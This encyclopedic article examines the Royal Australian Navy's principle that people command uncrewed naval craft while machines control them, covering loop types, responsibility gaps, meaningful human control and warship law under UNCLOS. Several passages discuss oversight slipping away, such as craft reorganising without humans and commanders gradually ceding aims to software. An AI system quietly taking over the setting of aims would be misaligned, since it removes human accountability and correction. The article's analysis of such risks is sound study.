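# Human command and trusted machine control of autonomous naval craft

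## What the principle says and where it comes from

"Human command and trusted machine control" is a principle for using uncrewed naval vessels, on the surface or underwater. Under the principle, people set a vessel's goal and answer for the result, while machines may do the work of reaching that goal. An operator may steer the vessel remotely, or it may be autonomous, meaning that a person gives it a goal and its software works out the tasks needed to reach it. The wording comes from the Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Strategy 2040*, a twenty-year plan for robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence (RAS-AI) that the navy released in October 2020.

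The navy defines command and control separately in the strategy's glossary, although everyday speech runs them together. Command is the authority that a member of the armed forces lawfully holds, by rank or appointment, to determine what subordinate forces are to achieve. Control is coordinating those forces towards the outcomes set under that command. For example, a ship's captain decides that the ship will be off a certain headland by dawn and is answerable if it runs aground on the way, while the helmsman keeps the heading. Autopilots have long done the helmsman's job, and nobody supposes that switching one on transfers command of the ship.

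The comparison with a helmsman fails in one respect, because an autonomous craft receives a goal rather than a heading and chooses its own headings. It is more like an officer of the watch who has orders to arrive by dawn but can choose the route. "Control" therefore now includes much of what used to be an officer's judgement.

The navy took both definitions from a 2019 concept for command and control that covers the whole Australian Defence Force. The split between people and machines is only implicit in the navy's glossary, because it assigns command to "a military member" and control to unspecified "elements". *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020), the joint concept that the Defence Force approved a month after the navy's strategy, says directly that command is a human function and that control may be a human function, a machine function or both.

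### How the wording developed

The strategy uses the phrase in a fairly technical sense. It appears under a design principle called "Australian Sovereign Control", where the navy requires new systems to fit into a single means of directing many robotic craft across a coalition force. The navy now calls the shared rules and standards for this the common control environment. "Trusted" therefore has a national sense as well as the ordinary one. The navy wants machines that behave as their commanders expect, and it wants the data and algorithms behind its control system to be sovereign, whoever built the hull.

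The navy's wording also varied. In its summary of the vision for 2040, it wrote "trusted human command and machine control", moving "trusted" from machine control to human command. Elsewhere it shortened the phrase to "human command/machine control". The position of one word should not be given much weight. The firmest statement about responsibility is in a separate passage on the navy's values, which requires human command to keep responsibility for the decision-making of these systems.

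Vice Admiral Michael Noonan, the Chief of Navy who released the strategy, made the phrase something closer to a motto. At a 2021 seminar of the Williams Foundation, an Australian defence think tank, he spoke of strengthening the coalition "with human command and trusted machine control" and of employing "ever more reliable, robust, and repeatable systems" (quoted in Laird, 2021, *The Integrated Distributed Maritime Force*). "Ever more" compares new systems with earlier ones. Noonan did not claim that machines are more reliable than sailors, which would need different evidence.

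The next document, the Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Campaign Plan 2025*, does compare machines with people. Under the plan, a craft that receives an order should carry out the commander's intent at least as lawfully and ethically as a person would in the same circumstances, even if it goes about the task differently. The plan is undated, but it cites a defence manual of April 2022, so the navy cannot have finished it before then. It repeats the 2020 definitions of command and control and adds one of "common control": the constraints that ensure "legal, ethical, reliable and repeatable employment" of systems that can run without continual human interaction. The adjectives now describe how the navy employs the machine rather than the machine itself, and "robust" is no longer among them.

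The plan also gives "human command" a second meaning. In a list of what common control should provide, it means a system's ability to operate within limits set by a human after losing direct contact with the commander. It is odd to treat command as a property of a machine when the plan's glossary defines it as an authority that a person holds. The two meanings are consistent if the second is a condition of the first, because a commander's authority can reach a craft that is out of contact only through limits that the craft still operates within. But someone who read only the second definition could conclude that a craft is under human command merely because a person entered its limits before it left port. That definition does not require the person to have had the authority to do so, or to have understood what the craft might do.

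The Royal Australian Navy promised to review the strategy in 2024, but it is unclear whether it did. In August 2026 its web page on the subject still offered the 2020 strategy and the Campaign Plan for download, and mentioned neither a review nor a successor. The navy may have reviewed the strategy internally, since it classifies much of its planning in this field. The 2020 text remains the public version, although the navy wrote it before it had most of the craft the principle now applies to.

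### Robust, reliable, repeatable

The strategy sets three requirements for machine control under the heading "Made for Australia". The Royal Australian Navy defines a robust system as one that can survive and perform in Australia's maritime environment, and a reliable system as one that people can trust to perform its tasks in an explicable way and within acceptable boundaries. It defines a repeatable system as one that gives high assurance that its behaviour will stay within bounds, so that its outcomes are dependable from one run to the next.

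"Reliable" means more here than it would in an engine manual, where it means roughly that the thing seldom breaks down. A craft that always finished its survey but took a route that nobody could afterwards explain would fail the navy's test. The navy's definition of "repeatable" is nearly circular (repeatable systems deliver repeatable outcomes). The useful phrase is "bounded behaviour", which the strategy's glossary does not define. It most naturally means behaviour that stays within limits of place, time and action that somebody has set in advance.

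The navy's requirement for repeatable outcomes is hard to reconcile with the glossary's definition of an autonomous system. The navy defines an automatic system as one that follows programmed rules and gives the same response to the same stimulus, whereas an autonomous one responds "in a probabilistic manner". Autonomous software works with likelihoods, so it can't be relied on to do the same thing twice. It might rate a sonar echo as 70% likely to be a rock on one pass and 55% on the next, because the water has changed, and then act differently. Vine adds that the answer can also shift when the data behind the system changes, and that a system with a goal may change its method of reaching it.

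The navy addresses this problem in the same glossary entry, where it notes that "deterministic controls" can regulate an autonomous system. A deterministic control is a fixed rule that overrides whatever the software proposes. Suppose a commander sends a craft to watch a rectangle of sea, twenty miles by ten, for five days. The software chooses the track according to wind, current and contacts, so ten such patrols would follow ten different tracks. On every patrol, one fixed rule turns the craft back whenever it comes within half a mile of the edge, and another brings it home on the fifth day.

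This works, but it delivers less than the design principle asks for, because limits only determine what a craft will not do. A craft could go round in a small circle for five days without breaking any limit and watch almost nothing, so "dependable outcomes" also requires evidence of how well the craft performs within its limits. A fixed rule is also only as dependable as the information that triggers it. The rule about the edge of the rectangle assumes that the craft can determine its position, which is usually easy on the surface with satellite navigation but much harder under water, where the signals do not reach. A rule to keep clear of fishing boats assumes that the craft can recognise them, which is again a probabilistic judgement.

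### Four types of control

The principle does not specify how closely people should watch the machine. The navy's glossary and the joint concept list the same four types of control. The examples on the right are only illustrations.

| Type | What people and machine do | Example at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Full human control | A person controls every function, directly or by remote control | An operator steers a survey boat from the pier |
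| Human in the loop | The system performs some functions, but a person must act to complete the task | A craft classifies a sonar contact and waits for an operator to confirm it |
| Human on the loop | The system performs every function, and a person may stop or change the outcome before the task ends | A craft turns to avoid a trawler while a watchkeeper ashore can overrule the turn |
| Human before the loop (also "human starts the loop") | A person sets the limits and starts the system, which then needs nobody | A submerged craft surveys a channel and surfaces with the results |

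Vine plots a system's technical sophistication and the degree of human control on separate axes, and the table should not be read as a scale of sophistication. A naval mine is a simple device, which Vine classes as merely automatic, but once laid it can detonate without anyone's permission. A very capable system may have a person confirming each step.

A single craft can also be under several types at once. Vine gives the example of an imaginary aircraft that a person supervises during take-off and landing and that flies its mission autonomously in between. Its sensors sort what they detect and show the results to an operator, who can correct them, and its weapons fire only after a human confirms the engagement. The commander chooses the type for each function, according to what the system can do and how much risk the mission allows, so calling a whole vessel "human on the loop" omits much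 of how it is controlled.

Vine also uses a category that the navy's glossary lacks, "autonomic" systems, which fall between automatic and autonomous ones. An autonomic system responds probabilistically but carries out tasks that a human has defined, while an autonomous system has only a goal and finds its own method. In 2020 he doubted that any system yet met the full definition of autonomous, and suggested that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, was perhaps the nearest. By his stricter definition, a craft that patrols between points on a chart and avoids collisions on the way is probably autonomic. The navy would call it autonomous, and most people writing about these vessels use the word just as loosely.

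### Why the sea is different

All of this would also apply to a robot in a warehouse, but operating at sea adds difficulties, the first of which is distance. The Royal Australian Navy puts Australia's maritime jurisdiction at more than 10 million square kilometres and its area of direct security interest at over a tenth of the Earth's surface. Many allies would consider the trip from a home port to an exercise area an expedition. At these distances, a craft that does not behave as intended may be days from anyone who could recover it.

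Communications are poor over those distances, and the navy plans for a network it describes as "finite and sparse". They are worse under water because ordinary radio hardly penetrates seawater. A person can be in or on the loop only while a link exists, so human-before-the-loop is the only type of control available for much of a submerged craft's mission.

Missions are also long. Vine says the Wave Glider, a small ocean-monitoring craft powered by waves and sunlight, can stay at sea for up to twelve months. The weather, traffic and military situation can all change in that time, after the commander has set the limits. The navy expects its systems to cope with Antarctic cold, tropical heat, strong currents, and the debris and shifted seabeds that follow a cyclone or tsunami. It trains and operates near the Great Barrier Reef, so a craft that fails there must do as little damage as possible.

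A naval craft on patrol shares the water with fishing boats, tankers and yachts, and international collision regulations govern how they keep clear of one another. Those rules assume a lookout who can see, hear and judge what the other vessel is about to do. The navy hopes AI will eventually help it comply with them better.

### The craft and the unit that runs them

Most of this was a plan in 2020, but the navy now has a dedicated unit, the Maritime Autonomous Systems Unit, which the Australian Department of Defence (2026) announced on 14 April 2026. The navy set it up under project SEA 1200, for long-range surveillance, reconnaissance and strike. The unit consists of an Uncrewed Systems Control Centre and a Deployable Vehicle Team. According to EX2's *Navy names autonomous systems unit*, Commander Chris Forward is its officer in charge. Laird (2026), in *Australia’s Maritime Autonomous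 Systems Unit*, considers the unit significant mainly because it brings together experiments and projects that had been scattered across the fleet.

The department named three kinds of craft for the unit to operate:

- **Bluebottle**, a surface vessel from the Sydney company Ocius, is the most numerous on public figures. Shephard Media's *Australia is ramping up its uncrewed surface fleet* counts 15 in the navy, with 40 more on the way after an announcement in March 2026. By September 2025 Bluebottles had sailed 145,828 nautical miles between them.
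- **Ghost Shark**, an extra-large autonomous submarine from Anduril Australia, began in 2022 as a project for three prototypes. Libertad Digital's *Australia arma sus drones submarinos Ghost Shark* (2026) reports a contract of September 2025, worth A$1.7 billion, for several dozen. The first delivery came in January 2026, according to Sözcü's *Mürettebatsız yeni silah 'hayalet köpekbalığı' sahaya iniyor*.
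- **Speartooth**, a smaller uncrewed submarine from the Australian company C2 Robotics, is also reaching the navy, as NewsInfo.Ru's *У флота Австралии появится больше свободы под водой* reports. The same outlet notes that the government has not disclosed the exact number of Ghost Sharks.

Besides these three, the Royal Australian Navy is investing in SEA 1905, a mine countermeasures and survey programme. The Campaign Plan described it as one of the navy's largest and most complex robotics programmes.

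Pat Conroy, the Minister for Defence Industry, said on 19 October 2026 that Ghost Sharks were coming off the production line "at an increasing rate", and announced that they would be able to carry mines and attack drones. The Straits Times' *Australia says unmanned submarine to carry mines, aerial drones* connects the spending with a shortage of ships, as Australia is retiring older crewed vessels and will not start commissioning their replacements until the next decade.

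## Why people should command what machines control

A fleet of Ghost Sharks and Bluebottles does little to reduce the number of sailors needed if every craft needs a crew ashore. When the Royal Australian Navy wrote its Campaign Plan, it needed four people on average to run one craft. It wanted one person to run four craft in the short term and eventually to run swarms, large groups of craft that coordinate among themselves. Machines will therefore have to take over work that people do now, which raises the question of why they shouldn't also take over command. The navy gives the premises of an answer in its two documents but never sets them out as an argument.

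### Speed and numbers

One argument starts from the pace of war at sea:

1. Some decisions will have to come faster, or in greater number, than people can make them.
2. Machines can make those decisions in time.
3. A navy that insists on human decisions there will lose ships and people it could have saved.
4. So machines should control the craft.

The navy supports the first premise by noting that weapons are gaining speed and range while commanders face a growing amount of data. It concluded in 2020 that not even teams of people would keep up. This is easy to believe about air defence, where a missile at twice the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about half a minute and several may arrive together.

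The first premise is harder to believe about a patrol craft that may meet nothing for days. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt compares supervising slow craft to watching paint dry, because attention wanes, and with it the supervisor's sense of being in charge. She treats speed, slowness and sheer numbers as separate problems. The first premise therefore holds for slow craft too, but because people cannot stay usefully attentive for weeks rather than because they think too slowly.

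This argument from speed supports machine control but not human command, and someone who expected every military decision to speed up could use it against human command. But some decisions leave much more time than others. Choosing which of six missiles to shoot down first takes a second or two, while the decision to send a ship within range of them usually takes days, and faster missiles don't shorten that much. The argument doesn't rule out human command because most command decisions are currently slow, though that could change.

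### Different strengths

The navy also compares what people and machines do well, and the comparison gives a second argument:

1. People are better at dealing with ambiguity, making moral decisions and thinking creatively.
2. Machines are better at sorting large amounts of data and at working precisely under time pressure, and a navy can better afford to lose them.
3. Deciding what to achieve draws mainly on the first set of abilities, and achieving it draws mainly on the second.
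4. So people should command and machines should control.

The navy does not state the third premise, which is only roughly true. For example, a survey craft that comes across a drifting lifeboat needs moral judgement in the middle of a control task.

The first premise is weaker still. Even in 2020 it was hard to reconcile with another entry on the Royal Australian Navy's list, that machines can find solutions people have never conceived. In the same strategy, the navy forecast that "values-based reasoning" by machines would mature in time for projects it was then planning. It expected judgement and abstraction to take longer and need more research, but did not call them impossible. If the forecast is right, this argument will eventually stop holding, and a navy that relied on it alone would have to hand over command piece by piece as machines caught up.

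### Someone to answer for it

The remaining argument concerns responsibility:

1. Someone must answer for the force a navy uses and for the harm its craft do by accident.
2. Only a person can answer for these things.
3. It is fair to blame a person only for what he or she was free to decide, could foresee and was able to affect.
4. So a person who meets those conditions must decide what the machines are to do.

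The third premise summarises three conditions for moral responsibility that Devitt takes from the philosophical literature: freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act. She notes that some philosophers would also hold a sentient machine responsible, if one existed. Apart from that possibility, the second premise looks secure. A navy can repair faulty software by rewriting it, but the family of a drowned fisherman would still have nobody to question.

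This is the best of the arguments, because it doesn't require people to be more skilful than machines. But the more a craft does by itself, the harder it is for anyone to meet the conditions in the third premise. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses the "responsibility gap" that results when a machine does harm and nobody had enough knowledge or control to be blamed fairly. The argument shows that a navy needs a responsible commander for each craft, but a government can't close the gap by declaring an officer responsible. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a tribunal may find it hard to convict an officer who lacked them.

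### Command by veto

Naval commanders have some experience of answering for decisions they did not make themselves. Under command by veto, a ship's captain lets a subordinate make certain decisions in the captain's name and steps in only to change or forbid one. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article explaining naval command to Australian Army readers, defines it as delegating command authority within set limits, in the delegating officer's presence, to speed up decisions.

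The practice developed because captains could no longer keep track of everything themselves. Before radar, a captain could follow events from the bridge and sleep in a cabin a few metres away. Radar and sonar then produced more information than anyone could combine on the bridge, so during the Second World War the US Navy began to collect it in a separate compartment, now usually called the operations room. Aircraft and guided weapons made battles so fast that no captain could stay informed and available around the clock.

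On a modern warship, the delegate is usually the principal warfare officer, who runs the fight from the operations room. The captain decides beforehand which responses this officer may order, and under what conditions. When a threat appears, the officer announces an intention and acts on it. The captain, who remains accountable throughout, hears the announcement and approves it by staying silent.

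The delegation covers mostly defensive and routine matters, and its extent depends on the threat and whether the captain is in the room. A warfare officer might answer a challenge from a foreign warship with an authorised reply and tell the captain immediately afterwards. The warfare officer can never authorise the launch of a land-attack missile such as the Tomahawk.

On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, a person sets the Aegis combat system in advance to fire a missile, or recommend firing, when a threat meets certain criteria. In one setting the system fires unless somebody stops it, and in another somebody must act before it can fire. This is good evidence for the principle because it shows that a navy has for decades separated accountability from the decision made at the moment of firing.

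The practice of treating a captain's silence as approval is poor evidence about a craft that is out of contact, because silence means approval only when the captain could have spoken. A captain can be present over a communication circuit, so a surface craft with a good link might qualify. The practice also depends on the captain and delegate sharing an understanding of tactics. A warfare officer who sees that the planned response no longer fits can say so, and can refuse an unlawful order, whereas a system will apply the criteria it was given.

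Navies have long sent vessels to operate out of contact. In the First World War, Lieutenant Henry Stoker took the Australian submarine AE2 through the Dardanelles with orders to sink any minelayers he saw and then "run amok" in the Sea of Marmara. His superiors could not supervise him, so they gave him an aim and left the rest to him, which armed forces now call mission command. But an order to "run amok" works only if the person receiving it already understands what it doesn't permit. In naval tradition, then, commanders delegate either to someone they can overrule or to someone out of reach whose judgement they trust. An autonomous submarine fits neither case, because it is out of reach and its judgement is in doubt.

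The US armed forces and most allied procedures use the term "command by negation" for command by veto. Under American joint doctrine, the subordinate is to act without delay while keeping the officer in tactical command informed. Neither the US Navy nor the Royal Navy appears to have a public formula for uncrewed craft that gives command to people and control to machines. For autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for human involvement suited to the context. Both describe how much a person should take part, whereas the Australian wording describes which job the person keeps.

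### Whether better machines change the answer

Greater reliability does not qualify a machine to command. Suppose a craft sent to mine a strait lays its mines in the right places on 98 runs out of 100. An engineer gets that figure by comparing each run with a task that somebody set. Even a perfect score would not be evidence that anyone should mine the strait. A more reliable craft also carries out a mistaken order more completely, so better machine control makes it more important that the commander chooses well.

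That reply works against anyone who infers authority from reliability, but not against someone who thinks machines will also become better at choosing the task. Imagine that over many exercises and some real operations, an AI system advises commanders when to attack, wait or withdraw. When they follow its advice, fewer sailors and civilians die for the same military result. On average, more people die when a commander overrules the system. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect something like this in parts of battlefield command. They argue that as the pace of operations rises, handing some functions to AI will help prevent deaths from friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive, so there will often be an ethical duty to do it. The Royal Australian Navy expects trusted autonomous systems to keep incidental harm to civilians to a minimum. If saving lives is a reason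 for machine control, it is hard to explain why it isn't also a reason for machine command.

Commanders should often defer to machines, and the best defence of human command starts from that concession. A captain who sets Aegis to fire automatically has judged that the system will do better than people in those conditions, and that judgement is part of commanding. Devitt finds a similar idea in John Stuart Mill, who held that a person can take advice and still make the decision, provided that the advice doesn't replace his own reasoning. A commander who ignores a demonstrably better adviser is therefore commanding badly, and the principle of human command doesn't require him to do so.

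Navies will also have the least evidence of better machine judgement for the decisions with the highest stakes. A navy can score a system on thousands of simulated missile attacks, but it will see very few decisions about whether to break a blockade, and it can't run any of them twice. Even "fewer deaths for the same military result" depends on someone having decided how to weigh sailors, civilians and results against one another, which is a large part of the job of commanders and governments.

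However, if a system really were better at every kind of decision, a commander who always deferred to it would add only formal approval, and one who sometimes refused would cause avoidable deaths. The defence of human command currently depends on the point about evidence, which could weaken. Human command probably causes few additional deaths where commanders may delegate fast defensive decisions, as they do with Aegis. It would cause more under a rule that forbade them to rely on a system with a well-established better record.

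### When nobody can intervene

Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that command means much once the commander can't intervene. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2021 for effective human supervision of these weapons, with timely intervention and the ability to switch them off. It also called for a ban on those that select people as targets and apply force to them. The underlying idea is that a person's command of a craft ends when they can no longer stop or redirect it.

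The usual name for what the critics want is "meaningful human control". In the version that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from the campaign group Article 36, people rather than computers should keep control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. The phrase won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of it, which left lawmakers and engineers unsure what to require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions:

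- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace what the system did back to at least one person in the chain of design and use.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defines tracking and tracing more exactly. Tracking means that the system would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. For example, a commander would want a craft to stop shadowing a contact that turned out to be a hospital ship, so a craft that would shadow it regardless fails this test. The reasons must also be ones people ought to act on, so a craft that carried out a commander's unlawful wish would also fail. Tracing requires a person who understands what the system can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

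Neither condition includes a live link, and here the philosophers differ from the Red Cross. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. A person in the loop may influence only the unimportant parts of a process, or may have so little information that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about people who supervise systems that run far faster than a person can think.

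So a link isn't enough, and scholars disagree about whether it is necessary. Among those whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven review, Roorda thinks that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control. O'Connell and Asaro insist that a person must start each attack with a decision made close to the time.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes narrow reasons close to an action, such as the intention to turn now, from more distant ones, such as the purpose of the turn. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly while failing the distant ones. Suppose a commander orders a submerged craft to watch a channel because a convoy will pass through it, and headquarters cancels the convoy on the third day. The craft goes on watching, risking discovery by an enemy for no purpose. Unless somebody foresaw the cancellation and wrote it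 into the orders, only a message can correct this. Tracking is therefore likely to get worse the longer a craft stays out of contact.

Devitt asks for "meaningful human command" instead. She argues that command can secure responsibility for how armed forces use a technology without constant direct control of it. People already accept responsibility for things that unfold slowly, such as a garden they plant in one season and harvest six months later. She proposes that a commander use an advance control directive to authorise what a system may do while nobody can intervene. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide.

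A commander who spends days with lawyers, engineers and simulations may understand a future attack better than an officer who has ten seconds to decide whether to press a stop button. If the Red Cross wants a person to really make the decision, the slower process sometimes achieves that better.

The medical comparison also supplies the main objection, which Devitt herself reports. Much evidence from health care suggests that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and no conversation covers all the possibilities. She replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that it will not revise the agreed instructions. Her first point helps, since planning for a narrow task is easier than planning for a death. Her second misses the problem, because a craft that can't depart from its instructions copes worse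 when circumstances change. The gardener also doesn't simply plant and leave, since he can water and weed for six months.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much can change between the last human decision and its effect. Devitt lists smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship among the less controversial uses of advance directives. A torpedo runs for minutes towards a target that somebody has just chosen. A craft that might use force after three weeks without contact is a much harder case, and the Red Cross's objection is strongest there. The objection is weak for an unarmed survey, where the worst result is probably a damaged reef or a collision, though either would be serious.

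In the Campaign Plan's second sense of "human command", the Royal Australian Navy asks only that a craft out of contact stay within its limits. Devitt describes an autonomous vessel close to a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard. The vessel could help, but doing so would reveal its position. If its limits don't cover this situation and it sails on, it is still under human command in this second sense, because it broke no limit.

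Somebody commanded the vessel to sail on only if the commander had considered such a case and decided that secrecy came first. Somebody can then answer for that decision. If nobody had thought of the case, there was no decision. The vessel behaves identically either way, so a definition that refers only to its behaviour can't distinguish command from the lack of it. The plan describes bounded behaviour, which falls short of command.

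Under the plan, craft would also organise themselves "without humans in the loop". After losing touch with their commander, larger craft would use AI to reassign smaller ones, for instance to keep following a suspicious vessel. This counts as control in the navy's sense as long as the commander wanted the vessel followed. If the vessel enters another country's waters, whether to keep following it is a new decision about what is worth achieving and at what risk, and the machines will make that decision unless the commander has already settled it.

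### Blame without control

Another objection is that the people present may be blamed for actions they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish examines well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases where people misattribute responsibility for an action to someone who had little control over the system, such as the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation survives, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen without anyone intending it.

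This could happen to a navy if a watchkeeper ashore were supervising four craft and one hit a yacht while she was dealing with another. Because she was on the loop, an inquiry could truthfully find that she had the power to intervene. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes the general case, in which controllers may stay technically in the loop, or legally liable, after they have lost the ability to steer the system effectively. Devitt adds that people who feel out of their depth may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, for fear of being blamed.

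Defenders of the principle can reply that it puts responsibility on command, not on whoever sits nearest the screen. An inquiry that applied it properly would ask who decided that one watchkeeper could supervise four craft near yachts. Devitt's conditions support this reply. She concludes that an otherwise sane and rational soldier is not responsible for a decision when a diminished role in the decision system has taken away the soldier's freedom, awareness and ability to act.

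Moving the blame up the chain of command only helps if the person at the top had more control. A commander may receive a craft that others chose, hear from its maker that it recognises yachts, and never see how it performed in failing light. Devitt holds that a commander who is given partial information to suit somebody's agenda isn't free enough to be morally responsible. The tracing condition helps here because it lets an inquiry look at designers as well as users.

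The principle withstands Elish's objection only if commanders have the information, time and authority to refuse a craft they distrust. A navy that declares its commanders responsible but denies them any of these has decided in advance that they will take the blame.

### When machines direct people

The title of *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* refers to a dispute about who will lead mixed teams of people and machines. The American writer Paul Scharre calls such a team a centaur, with a human head and an animal's body. One of his examples is a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The gun could work unsupervised, but a person authorises each engagement to protect friendly forces. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to look more like the minotaur, a man with a bull's head, because people will carry out directions given by AI.

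Sparrow and Henschke base their argument on which jobs are easier to automate. AI has advanced faster at tasks people find hard, such as sorting data and setting priorities, than robots have at tasks people find easy, such as handling objects in a cluttered room. People who direct work are therefore easier to replace than people who lift and repair things. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms decide where to store goods to save time, so workers couldn't find anything without a machine to tell them where to go. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes assigned by software, while sensors report on their driving. Sparrow and Henschke expect people aboard ships to keep loading weapons and servicing engines, but think existing or near-future AI could choose routes, run air defences and decide which targets matter most.

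Much of that list is control as the Royal Australian Navy defines it. A captain who accepts a computed route has still decided where the ship is going and why. The term "machine control" doesn't imply that only machines are controlled. A system that set the order in which sailors ashore repaired Bluebottles would be directing people, and would fit the principle as long as a person with authority had set the purpose. The sailors might dislike the work, but their complaint would be about working conditions rather than command. Uncrewed craft are also an awkward example for the minotaur argument, which holds that a navy can't replace human hands. They go to sea without crews, and the people who do the manual work on them are mostly on the quay.

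The serious part of the objection is that commanders could gradually lose command while formally keeping it. Deciding which targets matter most is close to deciding what to achieve. A commander with dozens of craft sees the situation largely as software summarises it, and chooses among options that software has prepared. The navy wants its common control environment to develop options beyond the capacity of a human operator. A commander may still be able to judge those options, since checking a plan is often easier than devising one. But a commander who can't see why a plan is good can only accept it on trust or refuse it blindly. After enough of this, the machine would in practice be setting the aims, even though a human still held the authority. The wording of the principle doesn't prevent that. A navy could look for signs of it by recording how often commanders reject or change the system's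 recommendations, and whether they can give their reasons.

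## Deciding who is in command

The first practical step is to name one officer who answers for the craft at every moment of its mission. A crewed ship hardly needs this, because the captain is aboard and the next most senior officer takes over if the captain dies. An uncrewed craft has no such default. Planners, operators, technicians and a watch officer may all handle it during a month-long patrol, and each could reasonably assume that someone else is in charge.

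A navy also has a legal reason to decide who commands an autonomous craft. Only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea in an international armed conflict, according to the US Navy's legal handbook, as cited in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*. These rights include attacking enemy vessels and stopping merchant ships to search them. The legal definition of a warship requires a commander, so a craft without one may lack these rights.

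### Article 29, condition by condition

The definition is in Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which states adopted in 1982. To be a warship, a craft must:

1. be a ship;
2. belong to the armed forces of a state;
3. carry external marks that distinguish warships of its nationality;
4. be under the command of an officer who holds a commission from that state's government and whose name is in the service list or its equivalent;
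5. be manned by a crew under regular armed forces discipline.

States wanted to tell warships from privateers, the private ships that governments once licensed to attack enemy trade. Nobody was thinking about robots.

UNCLOS does not define "ship", and Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* reports that lawyers still disagree over whether an uncrewed platform is a vessel. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, holds that Article 94 of UNCLOS requires ships to have crews, which would rule out uncrewed craft. Article 94 does oblige states to put each ship in the charge of a qualified master and officers. But Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the article is concerned with qualified and effective control and doesn't make the bridge the legal source of command. The objection has also weakened since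 2024, because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, now has a code for autonomous merchant ships under which a cargo vessel with nobody aboard is still a ship. The code is published in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

The conditions on ownership and marks are easy to meet. A navy can buy a Bluebottle and paint a number on it. Ownership would become awkward only if a company kept the craft and sold the navy its services.

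Article 29 requires an officer in command but does not specify where the officer must be. *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* (Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest study of the requirement. It applies the standard method for interpreting treaties and finds that armed forces understand "under the command" in various ways, and that the context and purpose of the treaties don't settle its meaning. It then examines the drafting history and what states have done since, and concludes that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that what matters is whether the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

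This fits naval history, since nobody doubts that Stoker's submarine was under command in the Dardanelles. It is also a convenient answer for Australia. Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja disclosed in an earlier article, *Command in the Age of Autonomy* (2020), that their research group receives Australian government money through a defence research centre for autonomous systems. This funding doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but other states may be harder to persuade.

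The test is also incomplete. A craft with a jammed rudder isn't fulfilling anyone's intent, yet a crewed ship with a jammed rudder would still have a captain. The test also relies on a commander's intent without identifying the commander. Article 29 fills this gap by requiring a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list, where a foreign government could look it up. A navy can therefore ask for both a named officer and a craft that is carrying out that officer's intent.

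Article 29 doesn't limit how many ships one officer may command. A navy could probably satisfy the article's wording by putting the head of its control centre in command of every craft at sea. But an officer with fifty craft can't know much about any of them, and would fail Devitt's conditions for responsibility. It makes more sense to name a commander for each mission, at a level where the officer can read and refuse the orders.

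The crew requirement is the hardest condition, because in ordinary English a manned ship has people aboard. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, thought uncrewed systems were unlikely to be warships even if they are ships.

The opposing argument is that if the crew condition exists to keep force in the hands of disciplined navies, operators ashore under naval discipline satisfy it. A witness before a UK parliamentary committee observed that UNCLOS has no rules for autonomous vessels because its drafters did not contemplate them, and turned to the general rules for interpreting treaties. Air law offers a precedent in the Harvard Manual, an expert restatement of the rules of air and missile warfare. *Harvard Manual relevant today* (ISMLLW, 2025) explains that the manual's crew requirement doesn't mean people must be aboard, so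 drones can be military aircraft. Unlike the treaty that uses the word "manned", however, the manual was not agreed by states.

The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* takes a middle position. It finds warship status at least arguable for a remotely controlled craft, but considers both command and crew problematic for a fully autonomous one. It is probably right about the crew. An operator steering from a pier does a helmsman's work, but nobody does a crew's work for a Ghost Shark that has been out of contact for a week. To argue that it has a crew, a lawyer would have to count the people who programmed it.

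Civilian personnel make it harder to decide who is in command. Lawfare describes two US uncrewed vessels, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, that had a civilian master mariner on the bridge, and questions how this affected the vessels' status and the military commander's responsibility. A contractor at a console ashore raises the same problem, because even the generous reading requires a crew under military discipline.

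### Warship, government ship or equipment

CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* describes three legal statuses under which a navy might operate a vessel. Their consequences differ more in war than in peace.

| Status | Immunity | Right to fight | Who would command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Complete on the high seas | All belligerent rights | A named commissioned officer, who may be ashore |
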